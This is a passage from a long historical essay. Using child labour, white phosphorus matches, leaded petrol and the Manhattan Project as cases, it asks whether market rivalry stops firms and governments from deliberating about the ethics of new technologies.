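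A selfish motive is compatible with the rivalry explanation, since a large owner who wants the law to bind his competitors because they undercut him is under the pressure Marx described. Marvel's argument matters more for judging the law. A rule that large firms help to write may protect children, or it may mainly drive out small competitors, and the owners will describe it as humane in either case. The same doubt applies to the potters, whose smaller competitors said they could not afford the machinery that would have replaced child labour. A law against employing young children would therefore have cost those smaller firms more.

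In *Child Labor and the Factory Acts* (1980), Clark Nardinelli found that child labour in textile mills was already declining before the 1833 Factory Act, because new machines needed fewer small children and parents sent fewer of them to work as family incomes rose. In his view, the Act worked like a tax on employing children and sped up a decline that would have happened anyway.

The potteries offer a useful comparison, because the law did not regulate them for another thirty years. The commission that reported in 1863 found that the age at which children started work had hardly improved since 1842, and many still began at six, seven or eight. Some potteries in Glasgow and Newcastle had replaced the children who turned the wheels with steam power, but in Staffordshire the men refused to accept it because they did not want to lose their children's wages. After twenty years the market had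 not ended child labour in the potteries, and the children of the first inquiry had grown up, though the market might eventually have ended it there too.

### Who gained from the machines

Ethical deliberation about the machines also includes who should benefit from them, which limits on hours did not decide. The economic historian Robert Allen calls the first decades of the factory system *Engels' Pause* (2009). Between 1780 and 1840 output per worker in Britain rose by 46 per cent, but real wages rose by only 12 per cent. Over the next sixty years wages grew faster than output per worker. Allen attributes the delay to the demand for capital. Industrialists needed to invest heavily, the share of income going to profits rose, and wages caught up only after enough capital had accumulated.

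Other historians, notably Gregory Clark, estimate that wages rose more than this before 1840. If Allen's figures are right, they weaken part of Nardinelli's explanation, since stagnant wages would have given most parents little extra money to keep their children at home. Factory families may have done better than average.

Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson apply this history to AI in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024). The economist David Ricardo at first believed that machinery would help workers as well as owners, but in 1821 he added a chapter to his *Principles* arguing that it could harm workers. Acemoglu and Johnson think the textile industry probably persuaded him, because it became one of the largest in Britain while cotton weavers' real wages did not rise for decades. They also cite the historian E. P. Thompson's point that people who moved from cottages to factories lost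 control over their time and worked under close supervision.

They conclude that automation raises wages only if it creates new tasks in which people are productive, or if other industries hire enough of the workers it displaces. Workers also need enough bargaining power to claim a share of the gains. AI may therefore raise average productivity while replacing many workers and making the remaining jobs worse. The comparison has limits, because the handloom weavers were a single trade, and millions of other people gained from cheap cloth. But it is still good evidence that a more productive technology may never benefit the workers who use it, since the gains came too late for many weavers.

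### White phosphorus

Matches that would strike on any rough surface came into general use in the 1830s. Their heads contained poisonous white phosphorus, and workers breathed its fumes as they mixed the paste, dipped the sticks and packed the boxes. A surgeon in Vienna identified the resulting disease in about 1845. It often began as toothache. The gums then swelled and formed abscesses, and the jawbone died. Surgeons removed part or all of the jaw in some patients, and others died.

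By 1863 about 1,800 children and young people were making matches in Britain, outnumbering adults two to one. According to Hansard, Lord Shaftesbury, who led the campaign for factory laws, told the House of Lords that an inspector had visited 48 match works and found only 14 tolerably safe. An Act of 1864 limited children's hours, required ventilation and banned women and young people from eating where matches were made. It did not ban white phosphorus or limit adults' hours, and the fumes continued to poison adult workers.

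Makers already had a safer material. Red phosphorus does not cause the disease, and Swedish manufacturers used it from the 1850s for safety matches, which light only on a prepared strip on the box. The London firm of Bryant and May bought the British rights in 1855. But safety matches cost more, and customers liked being able to strike a match on a wall or the sole of a boot. Bryant and May sold both kinds. There was no strike-anywhere match that was safe to make until 1898, when two French chemists, Henri Sévène and Émile Cahen, patented one that used another compound, phosphorus sesquisulphide.

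The Salvation Army tried to change the industry by example. In 1891 it opened a well-lit, well-ventilated factory in east London that made only safety matches and paid about twice the usual rate. It asked its supporters to pester shopkeepers until they stocked the brand, Lights in Darkest England. The matches were more expensive than ordinary ones, and too few people were willing to pay the difference. The business did not survive, and Bryant and May took over the factory in 1901. By then Bryant and May was giving up white phosphorus itself, so the Salvation Army may have helped to shame the industry into changing.

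### How a common rule helped the careful firm

To illustrate the Salvation Army's difficulty, suppose a batch of matches costs 20 pence to make with white phosphorus and 22 pence with a safe substitute, and that competition holds the price at 21 pence.

1. A firm that switches alone loses a penny on every batch, while its rivals each earn a penny.
2. If the country bans the use of white phosphorus, every home producer has costs of 22 pence. The price can rise to 23, and the careful firm earns a penny like everyone else. Customers pay twopence more.
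3. A foreign firm that still uses white phosphorus can make a batch for 20 pence, ship it for a penny and sell it for 22. The home producers lose their customers unless the country also bans imports.
4. Even then, the home producers lose their sales abroad. They can compete there on equal terms only if other countries adopt the same rule.
5. If one company owns the patent on the best substitute and charges twopence a batch to use it, its rivals have costs of 24 pence against its 22. They will oppose a ban until the patent expires or its owner gives it up.

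Governments dealt with these problems separately. Finland banned white phosphorus matches in 1872 and Denmark did so in 1874, which shows that a small country could act alone. Switzerland banned them in 1879, repealed the ban three years later after people kept making and selling them illegally, and banned them again in 1898.

A draft treaty of 1905 to ban white phosphorus matches would have taken effect only if Japan, a large exporter, joined, and Japan did not. In September 1906 Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Switzerland signed a convention at Berne without that condition, agreeing to ban the manufacture, import and sale of the matches. Most already had such laws or were about to pass them. Britain refused to sign, partly because its officials thought strict factory rules were enough, but it passed its own ban in 1908, which took effect in 1910.

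The United States also had the patent problem. The Diamond Match Company, the largest American producer, owned the American rights to the sesquisulphide match. Manufacturers had claimed that the jaw disease was rare in America, until a 1910 government report by the labour reformer John B. Andrews documented more than a hundred cases. Diamond offered to license the patent, but smaller companies did not want to depend on their main competitor. Diamond gave up the patent in January 1911 under pressure from reformers and President Taft, and any company could then use the process free of charge.

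Congress believed it had no power to forbid manufacture within a state, so in April 1912 it taxed white phosphorus matches instead. From July 1913 makers had to pay two cents per hundred matches, or ten cents on a box of 500, which made the matches far too expensive to sell. The same law banned imports and, later, exports. Diamond had less to fear than its competitors because it already knew how to make the safe match.

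The American law came 67 years after the discovery in Vienna. Competition does not explain the whole delay, because until 1898 a ban would have deprived people of a convenient product, and some governments thought that loss too great to justify one. After a harmless match that would strike anywhere became available that year, the signatories at Berne took eight years to pass their laws, Britain took ten and the United States took fourteen.

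Rivalry also does not easily explain why some firms did not change earlier when they could have afforded to. Bryant and May paid its shareholders dividends of more than 20 per cent a year in the 1880s, so it could have given up some profit to protect its workers. In 1898 a court fined it about £25 for failing to report 17 cases of the jaw disease.

France ended domestic competition in 1872 by creating a national monopoly on matches, which it first leased to a private company and then ran itself from 1890. The monopoly could set its own prices, yet it went on using white phosphorus for 26 years. Its workers formed a union, went on strike over the disease and won sick pay, so the state had to bear more of the cost of poisoning them. The monopoly switched to the new compound in 1898.

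## Leaded petrol, 1921 to 2021

Many firms made matches, but a single American company controlled the lead additive in petrol for more than twenty years. If competition is what stops firms from asking ethical questions, that company should have found it easier to ask them than the match makers did.

### Engine knock

A petrol engine compresses a mixture of fuel and air, then lights it with a spark. The more it compresses the mixture, the more work it gets from each litre of fuel. In an idealised engine, the share of the fuel's energy that becomes work is 1 − 1/r^0.4, where r, the compression ratio, is the largest volume of the cylinder divided by the smallest. The share is 45 per cent at a ratio of 4.5, which was typical of the early 1920s, and 51 per cent at a ratio of 6. Real engines turn much less of the energy into work, but they also improve as the ratio rises.

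Knock limits how much an engine can compress its fuel. As the flame crosses the cylinder, it heats and squeezes the unburned fuel. If the compression is too high, that fuel explodes before the flame reaches it. The driver hears a metallic rattle, and the engine loses power and may be damaged. Tetraethyl lead, an oily liquid that dissolves in petrol, breaks down in the hot cylinder into fine particles of lead oxide, which interrupt the reactions that cause the explosion.

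Charles Kettering, the head of research at General Motors (GM), had spent years looking for a way to stop engine knock. His team tried iodine, aniline and compounds of selenium and tellurium before his assistant Thomas Midgley tested tetraethyl lead in December 1921. Tetraethyl lead stopped the knock at one part in 1,300, so it was forty or fifty times as effective as anything they had tried before.

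### Alcohol and the patent

Kettering's team knew that alcohol and benzol, a by-product of coal, also prevented knock. But the fuel had to be at least a tenth alcohol, whereas about three cubic centimetres of tetraethyl lead was enough for a gallon. GM could also patent the use of tetraethyl lead in petrol and charge every refiner who wanted it, while nobody could patent alcohol, which any farmer with a still could make. In *Ethyl*, Kovarik (2005) disputes the industry's later claim that there had been no alternative.

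The practical case against alcohol was still reasonable. Kettering expected Americans to burn 15 billion gallons of petrol in 1926. Blending in one-tenth alcohol would have required 1.5 billion gallons of alcohol, made from roughly a fifth of the country's maize crop, while Prohibition was in force. Refining petrol differently may have been a better alternative. According to Environmental History's *Ten myths about leaded gasoline*, Kettering was in a hurry because Sunoco and other companies had begun selling high-octane petrol, which resists knock, without lead.

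GM also competed with Ford, which made nearly half the cars Americans bought before 1920. Rosner and Markowitz describe in *A 'Gift of God'?* how GM set out to win customers with comfort, style and power. Powerful engines needed better fuel, so this rivalry helps to explain why GM wanted the additive quickly. It explains less about the sale of the additive, because the companies best placed to compete had become partners. GM and Standard Oil of New Jersey owned the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, which sold the additive. The chemical company du Pont manufactured most of it and owned about a third of GM, as Kovarik notes in *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead*.

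### Warnings and deaths

The first warnings came before leaded petrol went on sale. According to LibreTexts' *Tetraethyllead*, a chemist in Germany who had worked on tetraethyl lead for years wrote to Midgley that it was "a creeping and malicious poison" and had killed a senior scientist at his university. In October 1922 William Mansfield Clark, a chemist at the US Public Health Service, warned his superiors of a serious menace to public health. He thought lead dust from exhausts would hang low over busy streets.

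One of Clark's colleagues proposed that the service run its own experiments. The director of the relevant division objected that these might take a year and advised relying on the industry for data. When the Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, asked du Pont about the danger, Midgley replied that nobody had yet collected experimental data, but that the average street would probably be free of detectable lead. Leaded petrol went on sale on 1 February 1923.

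GM then paid the US Bureau of Mines to study the exhaust. According to Rosner and Markowitz, the contract left the Bureau fairly free to report its conclusions in September 1923. By June 1924 it required the Bureau to submit manuscripts to the company for comment, and in August Ethyl asked for and got the right to approve them. Bureau officials even avoided the word "lead" in letters to one another, in case a newspaper saw them.

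Meanwhile, workers who made and handled the concentrated liquid were dying. At du Pont's plant in Deepwater, New Jersey, so many of them hallucinated insects that they called the building the House of the Butterflies. In October 1924, at Standard Oil's works at Bayway, also in New Jersey, five of 49 workers died and 35 others had severe symptoms. Kovarik's *The Ethyl conflict & the media* counts at least 17 deaths across the industry. New York City, Philadelphia and other places banned leaded petrol. The day after the last Bayway victim died, the Bureau of Mines published preliminary findings that cleared the exhaust.

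The companies were right that these men had handled the pure liquid and that drivers faced a far smaller dose. But Midgley also blamed the victims for carelessness. At a news conference he washed his hands in tetraethyl lead to show it was harmless, although he had taken a long holiday the year before to recover from lead poisoning.

### The conference of May 1925

Cumming called a conference in Washington for 20 May 1925. The companies sent Kettering, Midgley and several executives. City and state health officers attended, as did scientists from Harvard, Yale, Columbia and other universities, and officers from the Army and Navy. The American Federation of Labor and the Workers' Health Bureau, a group that campaigned for safer workplaces, represented workers. In the 1920s, the makers and critics of a technology rarely met in such numbers. The discussion lasted less than eight hours, including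 lunch.

Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, used his measurements of carbon monoxide in New York traffic to estimate how much lead people would breathe. If every car used leaded petrol and all the lead left the exhaust, someone who spent ten hours in a busy street would inhale about half a milligram. He cited an authority who thought one milligram a day would almost certainly cause poisoning. The Surgeon General could investigate leaded petrol but had no power to ban it. Henderson wanted Congress to give the government the same powers over such substances as it had over food.

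Alice Hamilton, a Harvard professor and a leading expert on industrial poisons, doubted that any lead industry had ever become entirely safe. Factories could at least supervise their workers, she said, but "how are you going to control the whole country?" She asked the chemists to find something else, and gave a British example from the First World War. Workers who varnished fighter planes had fallen ill from the solvent, and twelve had died. Members of Parliament asked about every death, and in 1917, when Britain badly needed aircraft, the government announced that it had found a substitute. If Hamilton's account is accurate, this is a small example of restraint under very strong rivalry.

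Frank Howard of Ethyl called the additive an "apparent gift of God" that would save petroleum, which he said industrial civilisation depended on. He thought abandoning it because of fears would be a blunder. Grace Burnham of the Workers' Health Bureau answered that it had been no gift of God to the men it killed. When Howard said the company's decision was difficult, Henderson replied that the developers had asked him in 1922 to investigate. He had agreed on condition that he could work freely, and they had dropped the matter. Ethyl's representative said the company had since gone to the Bureau of Mines and Columbia University.

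By then Ethyl had already suspended sales, but participants argued over who would take credit for the decision. According to the US Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference to Determine Whether or Not There Is a Public Health Question* (1925), two health officials proposed a resolution calling for a committee to investigate and for distribution to stop until it reported. Howard was inclined to agree that sales should stop, but objected "most strenuously" to the conference saying so. The final version, which passed unanimously, only endorsed the company's decision as wise.

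The delegates asked whether anyone should use the technology and who would benefit before it had spread very far, which meets most of the definition of ethical deliberation. States and cities could ban sales within their own borders, as some already had. But of those present, only the owners could stop sales nationwide, and they made sure they kept that decision.

### Seven months

The resolution asked for a report by 1 January if possible. That deadline came from the health officials, though critics later saw it as favouring the industry. Henderson himself thought six to eight months was a reasonable time to ask for. The officials seem to have expected that a long study would be politically impossible while the product was off the market.

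The committee's investigators examined 252 men in Ohio. Of these, 61 worked in factories with known exposure to lead dust and served as a comparison. The rest were divided like this:

| | Ordinary petrol | Leaded petrol |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 36 | 77 |
| Garage and filling-station workers | 21 | 57 |

The committee found that some men had stored small amounts of lead in their bodies, but no clear case of poisoning from leaded petrol. In January 1926 it concluded that there were at present no good grounds for prohibiting leaded petrol, provided that the states regulated its distribution and use.

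A study of this size could easily miss a serious problem. If leaded petrol made one exposed person in a hundred recognisably ill within two years, there would still be about a 26 per cent chance that none of the 134 exposed men was ill. The investigators examined no children, and they admitted, in a document published with *Regulations Proposed Following the Tetra-Ethyl Lead Investigation*, that men harmed by the work might already have left it.

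The committee knew it had established little, and warned that wider use might create new conditions and that slight storage of lead in the body could eventually cause chronic disease. It urged the government to continue the research and to ask Congress for the money. Ethyl went back on sale in 1926, but the government did not continue the research.

### Kehoe's rule

Robert Kehoe, a physician at the University of Cincinnati who worked for the industry, took over the investigation instead. The conference had resolved that it should use only public money. Kehoe wrote in 1928 that the industry should pay for further studies because there was no evidence of immediate danger. GM, du Pont and Ethyl financed his laboratory, and for nearly four decades he was the main authority on lead in petrol.

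At the conference Kehoe had said that nobody should discard so valuable a product "on the basis of opinions", and that if anyone showed an actual hazard, Ethyl would stop selling it at once. Under what historians call Kehoe's rule, harm must be proved before use is restricted, so sales continue in the meantime. The promise to stop also means little if the people looking for the hazard depend on the seller. Kovarik estimates that 90 per cent of American petrol contained lead between 1930 and 1976.

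Henderson preferred the opposite rule, under which a company could not introduce such a substance until somebody proved it harmless. This rule also has a problem, because nobody can rule out every harm. An industrial health official from Pennsylvania pointed out at the conference that the same reasoning would count against storage batteries and lead paint. Lead paint did turn out to be a serious danger to children. The committee's proposal lay between the two rules and would have allowed sales while publicly funded independent scientists kept looking for harm.

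Kehoe also relied on a scientific claim that Joseph Aub of Harvard had already disputed at the conference. Kehoe had found lead in the excreta of men from Columbus, Ohio, where he said nobody sold leaded petrol, and he came to regard some lead in the body as natural and harmless. Aub said he found no lead in ordinary people when he used modern methods. Kehoe's claim depended on whether his comparison group was really unexposed.

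### Patterson's clean laboratory

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, came to study lead pollution by accident. In the 1950s he used the lead in meteorites to calculate the age of the Earth, but lead from the air, the water and his own equipment kept contaminating his samples. He built an unusually clean laboratory to keep it out. He later found far more lead near the surface of the sea than in the deep ocean, as one would expect if most of it had arrived recently from the air.

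In *Contaminated and Natural Lead Environments of Man* (1965), Patterson argued that Kehoe had confused typical levels of lead with natural ones. He estimated that Americans had about a hundred times as much lead in their blood as they would have without pollution. If he was right, the men Kehoe had treated as unexposed had also been exposed to lead pollution. Patterson and his colleagues later found several hundred times as much lead in recent Greenland snow as in ice nearly 3,000 years old, with the steepest rise after 1940. The American Petroleum Institute, which had paid for some of his earlier research, did not renew its support.

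### The phase-out

Patterson's findings were only part of the reason lead was removed from petrol. GM had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, and by 1970 it needed a way to meet new limits on exhaust pollution. It chose the catalytic converter, which lead ruins. From 1974 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required large filling stations to sell unleaded petrol, and it ordered refiners to reduce the lead in the rest. Ethyl sued, but in 1976, fifty years after the committee's report, a federal appeals court ruled for the agency. The decision rejected Kehoe's rule by allowing the agency to act on a significant risk without first proving actual harm.

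Between 1976 and 1980 the average amount of lead in Americans' blood fell by 37 per cent, roughly in step with the lead in their petrol. The Reagan administration considered relaxing the limits on lead in petrol, but instead ordered a cut of about 90 per cent by 1986. EPA economists had calculated that the benefits would be roughly three times the cost, even without counting deaths from heart disease. The EPA estimated in 1985 that there may have been as many as 5,000 such deaths a year (cited in Type Investigations, 2000). The United States completely banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in July 2021, though some propeller aircraft still use leaded fuel.

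The American government took more than half a century to eliminate leaded petrol, whereas it had taxed white phosphorus matches out of existence fourteen years after a good substitute appeared.

### An estimate of the damage

The best-known estimate of the harm to American children comes from McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US Population Exposed to Adverse Lead Levels in Early Childhood*. They used national blood surveys, which began in 1976, and estimated children's blood lead for earlier years from leaded petrol sales. They then applied the relationship other studies had found between lead in early childhood and later IQ, and added up the losses for everyone alive in 2015.

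The estimated loss was 824 million IQ points in total, or about 2.6 per person. People born in the late 1960s lost nearly six points on average. The estimate includes lead from paint, pipes and other sources, so it overstates the loss from petrol alone, and the figures before 1976 are reconstructed. But petrol was the largest source for most of these children, and the fall in blood lead after 1976 supports the method.

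### What people could have known in 1925

Nobody at the conference predicted this. Doctors could not yet test blood for lead, nobody had compared the test scores of children with different exposures, and a loss of two or three points cannot be noticed in any one child. Henderson also greatly overestimated the dose. His estimate of half a milligram in ten hours implies about 110 micrograms of lead per cubic metre of air, whereas surveys of American cities in the early 1960s found averages of around 2. He expected recognisable lead poisoning, which most people never developed. The industry's defenders can fairly say that some of the critics' reasoning was wrong, although their conclusion was right.

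That defence is weaker than it looks. LibreTexts reports that a Harvard study, begun around 1920 with money from lead manufacturers, had already shown that lead builds up in the body. Aub calculated that leaded petrol could scatter 50,000 tons of lead over the country every year, which was well below the eventual peak. He did not know whether that would poison anyone, but thought somebody should first prove it would not. Henderson warned that the harm would develop so slowly that nearly every car would be using the fuel before the public noticed.

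This is close to Collingridge's dilemma, in which the people in charge cannot foresee the effects early enough. But the committee in 1926 knew that there might be harm and how to look for it, even though it did not know what the harm would be. Ignorance can excuse the decision to resume sales that year, but it is a poor excuse for the next forty years, because much of it came from leaving the research to the seller.

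### Market power

The rivalry explanation fits the first years best, when GM was trying to catch up with Ford and other refiners were developing better petrol. But Ethyl then stopped selling for months, and no competitor overtook it. Its lead should have given it time to deliberate, and it had patents to protect it afterwards. It could have paid for years of independent research while it sold the product, as the committee wanted.

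Market power may have made deliberation harder. Suppose an additive earns its industry $10 million a year, and a laboratory to defend it costs $1 million. If twenty equal firms share the market, each earns $500,000 and none will pay for the laboratory alone. A single owner will pay for it, because it keeps all $10 million. A monopolist can more easily afford to study whether its product is safe, but it also loses more if the product turns out to be unsafe.

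Ethyl's market position also weakened the pressure on refiners to compete on safety. In 1936 the Federal Trade Commission ordered a competing refiner to stop telling customers that leaded petrol was dangerous. Four years later the Supreme Court ruled that Ethyl had illegally used its licences to control dealers and prices. If there had been more competition and refiners had been free to advertise the dangers of leaded petrol, some might have promoted their fuel's safety as well as its power.

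Indifference to outsiders fits this case better than short-term thinking, which doesn't explain much. Kettering had worked on the problem for about ten years, and he and Howard talked about saving petroleum for the future, but the children who breathed the exhaust didn't buy petrol. GM's later change of mind also suggests self-interest more than habit, since it gave up lead after it had sold Ethyl and had a product of its own to protect.

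A private letter by Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official, gives some evidence for the efficiency explanation. He agreed with a colleague that lead did not belong in the human body. But he feared that "human progress cannot go on under such restrictions", and thought Americans had to accept such hazards to survive among the nations. He was also a paid consultant to Ethyl, so one can't be sure how much of this he believed. Efficiency also became an argument against lead once the EPA's economists counted the harm to children, and their calculation helped to remove it from petrol.

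## The atomic bomb, 1939 to 1950

Unlike Ethyl's owners, who had patents and no close competitor, the scientists who began work on the atomic bomb thought that Nazi Germany was ahead of them and would use the weapon if it got one first. This fear put them under very strong pressure to skip ethical questions. It ended several months before anyone dropped an atomic bomb, so one can compare how people behaved before and after.

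### Racing Germany

When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases energy and more neutrons, which can split other nuclei in a chain reaction. The German chemist Otto Hahn discovered this splitting, called fission, in December 1938 and published his finding almost at once.

In March 1939 the physicists Leo Szilard, Edward Teller and Enrico Fermi met in New York to decide whether to publish papers on the possibility of a chain reaction. According to Toby Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), Szilard and Teller wanted secrecy, and Fermi, who wanted to publish, accepted the majority's decision. Their agreement was a small forerunner of the moratorium that biologists tried in the 1970s. But Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris defeated it by refusing a similar request and publishing in March and April. A week after the second article, German officials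 held a secret meeting on fission.

In early 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugees in Britain, calculated that a bomb might need only a pound or two of a rare form of uranium. They warned the government that no shelter would protect people from it, and that the best reply to a German bomb would be to threaten to use one in return. They also wrote that Britain might not want to use such a weapon because its radioactivity would kill so many civilians. The first practical proposal for a bomb therefore included an ethical argument for building it as a deterrent. Frisch later explained that keeping quiet had not seemed a real option to them, because some German had probably had the same idea.

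The Americans had time for a longer discussion, though not by design. Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about the bomb in a letter of August 1939. According to Ord, the project was then run for three years by a poorly managed committee with little money. The committee's head filed away a British report showing that a bomb was feasible. The United States spent about $15 million on the bomb in those years and $1.8 billion in the next three. Lack of time can't explain why so few people discussed what the bomb was for during the slow years.

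Secrecy explains more. On 9 October 1941 Roosevelt told Vannevar Bush, who ran wartime research, to press ahead and to keep policy within a small group of senior officials. Bush then told the scientists not to consider, discuss or suggest policy. Ord calls this a large mistake, because the scientists went on to produce much of the best thinking about the bomb while the politicians spent very little time on it.

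In the summer of 1942 Teller asked whether the heat of a bomb might ignite the air or the oceans, a question that could have stopped the work. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, later wrote that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind. If he meant it, he was willing to lose the race, but he never had to choose, because further calculations convinced Teller and the others that the danger was not real. Because the project was secret, outsiders could not review the calculations. Ord points out that American scientists made a serious error in a comparable calculation in 1954, when a hydrogen bomb exploded with three times the energy they had predicted.

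In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams are often safer when they don't know how close their rivals are, but Ord describes a case where ignorance made things worse. By 1943 some Manhattan Project scientists feared that Germany had been running a reactor for years and might poison Allied food with radioactive material, so they began to study how to do the same. Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, wrote to Fermi that they should not attempt it unless it could kill half a million men. The scientists dropped the idea after deciding that Germany was unlikely to try it.

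### After the German threat ended

Germany gave up trying to build a bomb in 1942. Allied investigators found good evidence of this in November 1944, when they captured a German physicist's papers in Strasbourg.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the British team at Los Alamos so that the Allies could deter Hitler. *Rotblat Account* recalls that General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, said at dinner in March 1944 that the project's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat wrote this some forty years later and did not claim to have the exact words. In an interview quoted in *Joseph Rotblat*, he said he stayed for several more months because the Germans might still have found a shortcut. He resigned when he learned late that year that they had abandoned their bomb project.

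The head of security at Los Alamos produced a file accusing Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat showed that much of it was invented. He still had to promise not to tell anyone why he was leaving, and said instead that he was worried about his wife in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail. Because he was forbidden to give his reasons, his departure could not start a discussion.

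Rotblat later listed the reasons his colleagues gave for staying. The most common was curiosity about whether the calculations were right. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He thought most scientists were content to let other people decide how to use their work.

At least one group at Los Alamos discussed the bomb's effect on civilisation, at a meeting called by Robert Wilson, a young physicist. Wilson remembered Oppenheimer arguing that the world had to learn about the bomb before the war ended, or the new United Nations would be founded in ignorance of it and the next war would be nuclear. In *Atomic Weapons and American Policy*, Oppenheimer (1953) recalled an impression among the bomb's makers that it might end great wars altogether. This was a moral argument for finishing the bomb that did not depend on Germany.

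The people in charge had never seen the project as being only about Germany. The committee overseeing it had discussed the Japanese fleet as a first target as early as May 1943. In a paper for the new president, Harry Truman, Groves wrote that the bomb was meant to win the war sooner and keep the United States ahead in atomic weapons (Groves, 1945, *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*). He also wrote, "The target is and was always expected to be Japan" (quoted in Burr, 2005, *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*). Therefore only the scientists lost their original reason for the work in late 1944, and most of them soon found another.

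Money also mattered. By Szilard's account, James Byrnes, who soon became secretary of state, told him in May 1945 that Congress would want to know what it had got for $2 billion. Ord condemns this reasoning as a sunk-cost fallacy, vanity or electioneering, and it was an indefensible reason for dropping the bomb. The financial argument for finishing the bomb was better. One of the methods for separating uranium took 27 per cent of the project's budget, and 89 per cent of that went on building the plant rather than running it. By 1945 the government had paid for most of what it needed, so another few months of work cost little compared with what the bomb might achieve.

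Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, also expected the bomb to help in disputes with the Soviet Union. In May 1945 he described it in his diary as the "master card" of American diplomacy.

### The Interim Committee

Truman became president on 12 April 1945 and had his first full briefing on the bomb on 25 April. According to Wellerstein's *The Most Awful Responsibility*, the meeting lasted 45 minutes at most, although Groves had brought a 23-page report. Truman complained that he didn't like reading papers. In his own memorandum, which was only three pages long, Stimson warned that the weapon might destroy civilisation if nobody controlled it.

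In May, with Truman's approval, Stimson set up the Interim Committee to advise on the bomb and on atomic policy after the war. Its eight members were officials and scientific administrators, and a Scientific Panel of Compton, Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Oppenheimer advised them. Groves later said that the committee's purpose was less to give advice than to show that the War Department had not decided alone. He is quoted in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Interim Committee* (2014), which lists six options that were under consideration that spring:

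1. Use the bomb to support an invasion of Japan.
2. Demonstrate it before observers.
3. Demonstrate it against a military target.
4. Attack a military target.
5. Attack a city after a warning.
6. Attack a city without warning.

The options did not get equal attention. The Target Committee (1945), a group of officers and scientists, met in Oppenheimer's office on 10 and 11 May to discuss how to carry out an attack and which cities to choose. The Interim Committee's main meeting, on 31 May, lasted five and a quarter hours, not counting lunch, but it also covered the future of atomic research, secrecy and relations with the Soviet Union. Participants discussed Lawrence's suggestion of a demonstration mostly over lunch.

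The objections to a demonstration were reasonable. The Department of Energy's *Debate over How to Use the Bomb* reports fears that the bomb might fail, that Japan might shoot down the plane or move American prisoners into the area, and that a real attack after a demonstration would lose its shock. The next day the committee recommended using the bomb as soon as possible, without warning, on a war plant surrounded by workers' homes. Compton said it had seemed "a foregone conclusion" that the United States would use the bomb.

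The question went back to the Scientific Panel. On 16 June, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) wrote in *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* that they could "propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war". They added that scientists had no special competence in political or military problems. In 1954 Oppenheimer said that the panel "didn't know beans" about the military situation in Japan.

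A demonstration did not have to be likely to succeed to be worth trying. Going by Ord's figures, the two bombs killed roughly 224,000 people within five months. Suppose that a successful demonstration would have spared them all, that the war was killing 5,000 people a day across Asia, and that a failed demonstration would have made it last d days longer. The demonstration would have saved lives on average if its chance of success, p, satisfied

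p × 224,000 > (1 − p) × 5,000 × d

A demonstration would need a 6 per cent chance of success to justify a delay of three days, 18 per cent for ten days, and 40 per cent for a month. This calculation leaves out the risk that a failed demonstration would weaken the effect of later bombs, and any effect on the arms race. The panel could have considered all this and still rejected a demonstration, but its short report doesn't estimate the chance of success or the delay.

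### The Franck Report and the Szilard petition

A committee at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by the Nobel laureate James Franck, argued that a surprise attack would start an arms race and ruin the chance of international control. It proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island. The committee had about ten days to work. Compton briefed the laboratory on 2 June and sent its report to Stimson on 12 June, with his own reservations.

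The Interim Committee confirmed its recommendation at a meeting on 21 June. Burr's documents show that Stimson's assistant summarised the Franck Report for him on 26 June, too late to affect that meeting. On 27 June Ralph Bard, the under secretary of the navy and a member of the committee, wrote that the United States should give Japan a preliminary warning. Burr notes a claim that Bard argued his case to Truman in person, but Bard later denied this, and the White House appointment logs support his denial.

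On 17 July, the day after the first successful test in New Mexico, Szilard and 69 others at the Manhattan Project signed a petition to Truman. They asked him to consider the danger of an arms race, and not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender knowing the full terms. Two days later the Interim Committee (1945) was already discussing future weapons research.

That month, 150 scientists in Chicago answered a poll on how to use the bomb. Only 15 per cent chose whatever way was militarily most effective. The most popular answer, with 46 per cent, was a military demonstration in Japan followed by another chance to surrender before "full use". A military demonstration could have meant an attack on a town, so the poll does not show that most of the scientists opposed the way the bomb was used.

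Ord writes that Byrnes kept the petition from Truman. In the usual account, Compton sent it through Army channels, Groves held it until 1 August, and it then stayed in Stimson's office. The Army had already issued the order to attack on 25 July, while Truman was in Germany for the Potsdam conference. Britain's agreement, which a 1943 treaty required, was also a formality. According to minutes published by the State Department, a joint committee "took note" of it.

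### Whether more deliberation would have mattered

Several historians doubt that a longer discussion would have saved Hiroshima. The most plausible alternative to an attack was to promise that Japan could keep its emperor. Officials debated this more fully than the story of the lunch suggests. Joseph Grew, a former ambassador to Japan, pressed Truman to make the promise, and other senior diplomats opposed him. Burr quotes the historian Herbert Bix's view that Japan's leaders would "probably not" have surrendered even with such a promise. Richard Frank points out that the Japanese army also wanted terms that would let it rise again, which no Allied government could have accepted.

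Historians also disagree about whether Truman actually decided to use the bomb. Gar Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin, both critical of the bombing, think he made a real choice among several kinds of diplomacy and warfare. Barton Bernstein finds that he never questioned the assumption that the United States would use the bomb, and Robert Norris describes his decision as one "not to override previous plans".

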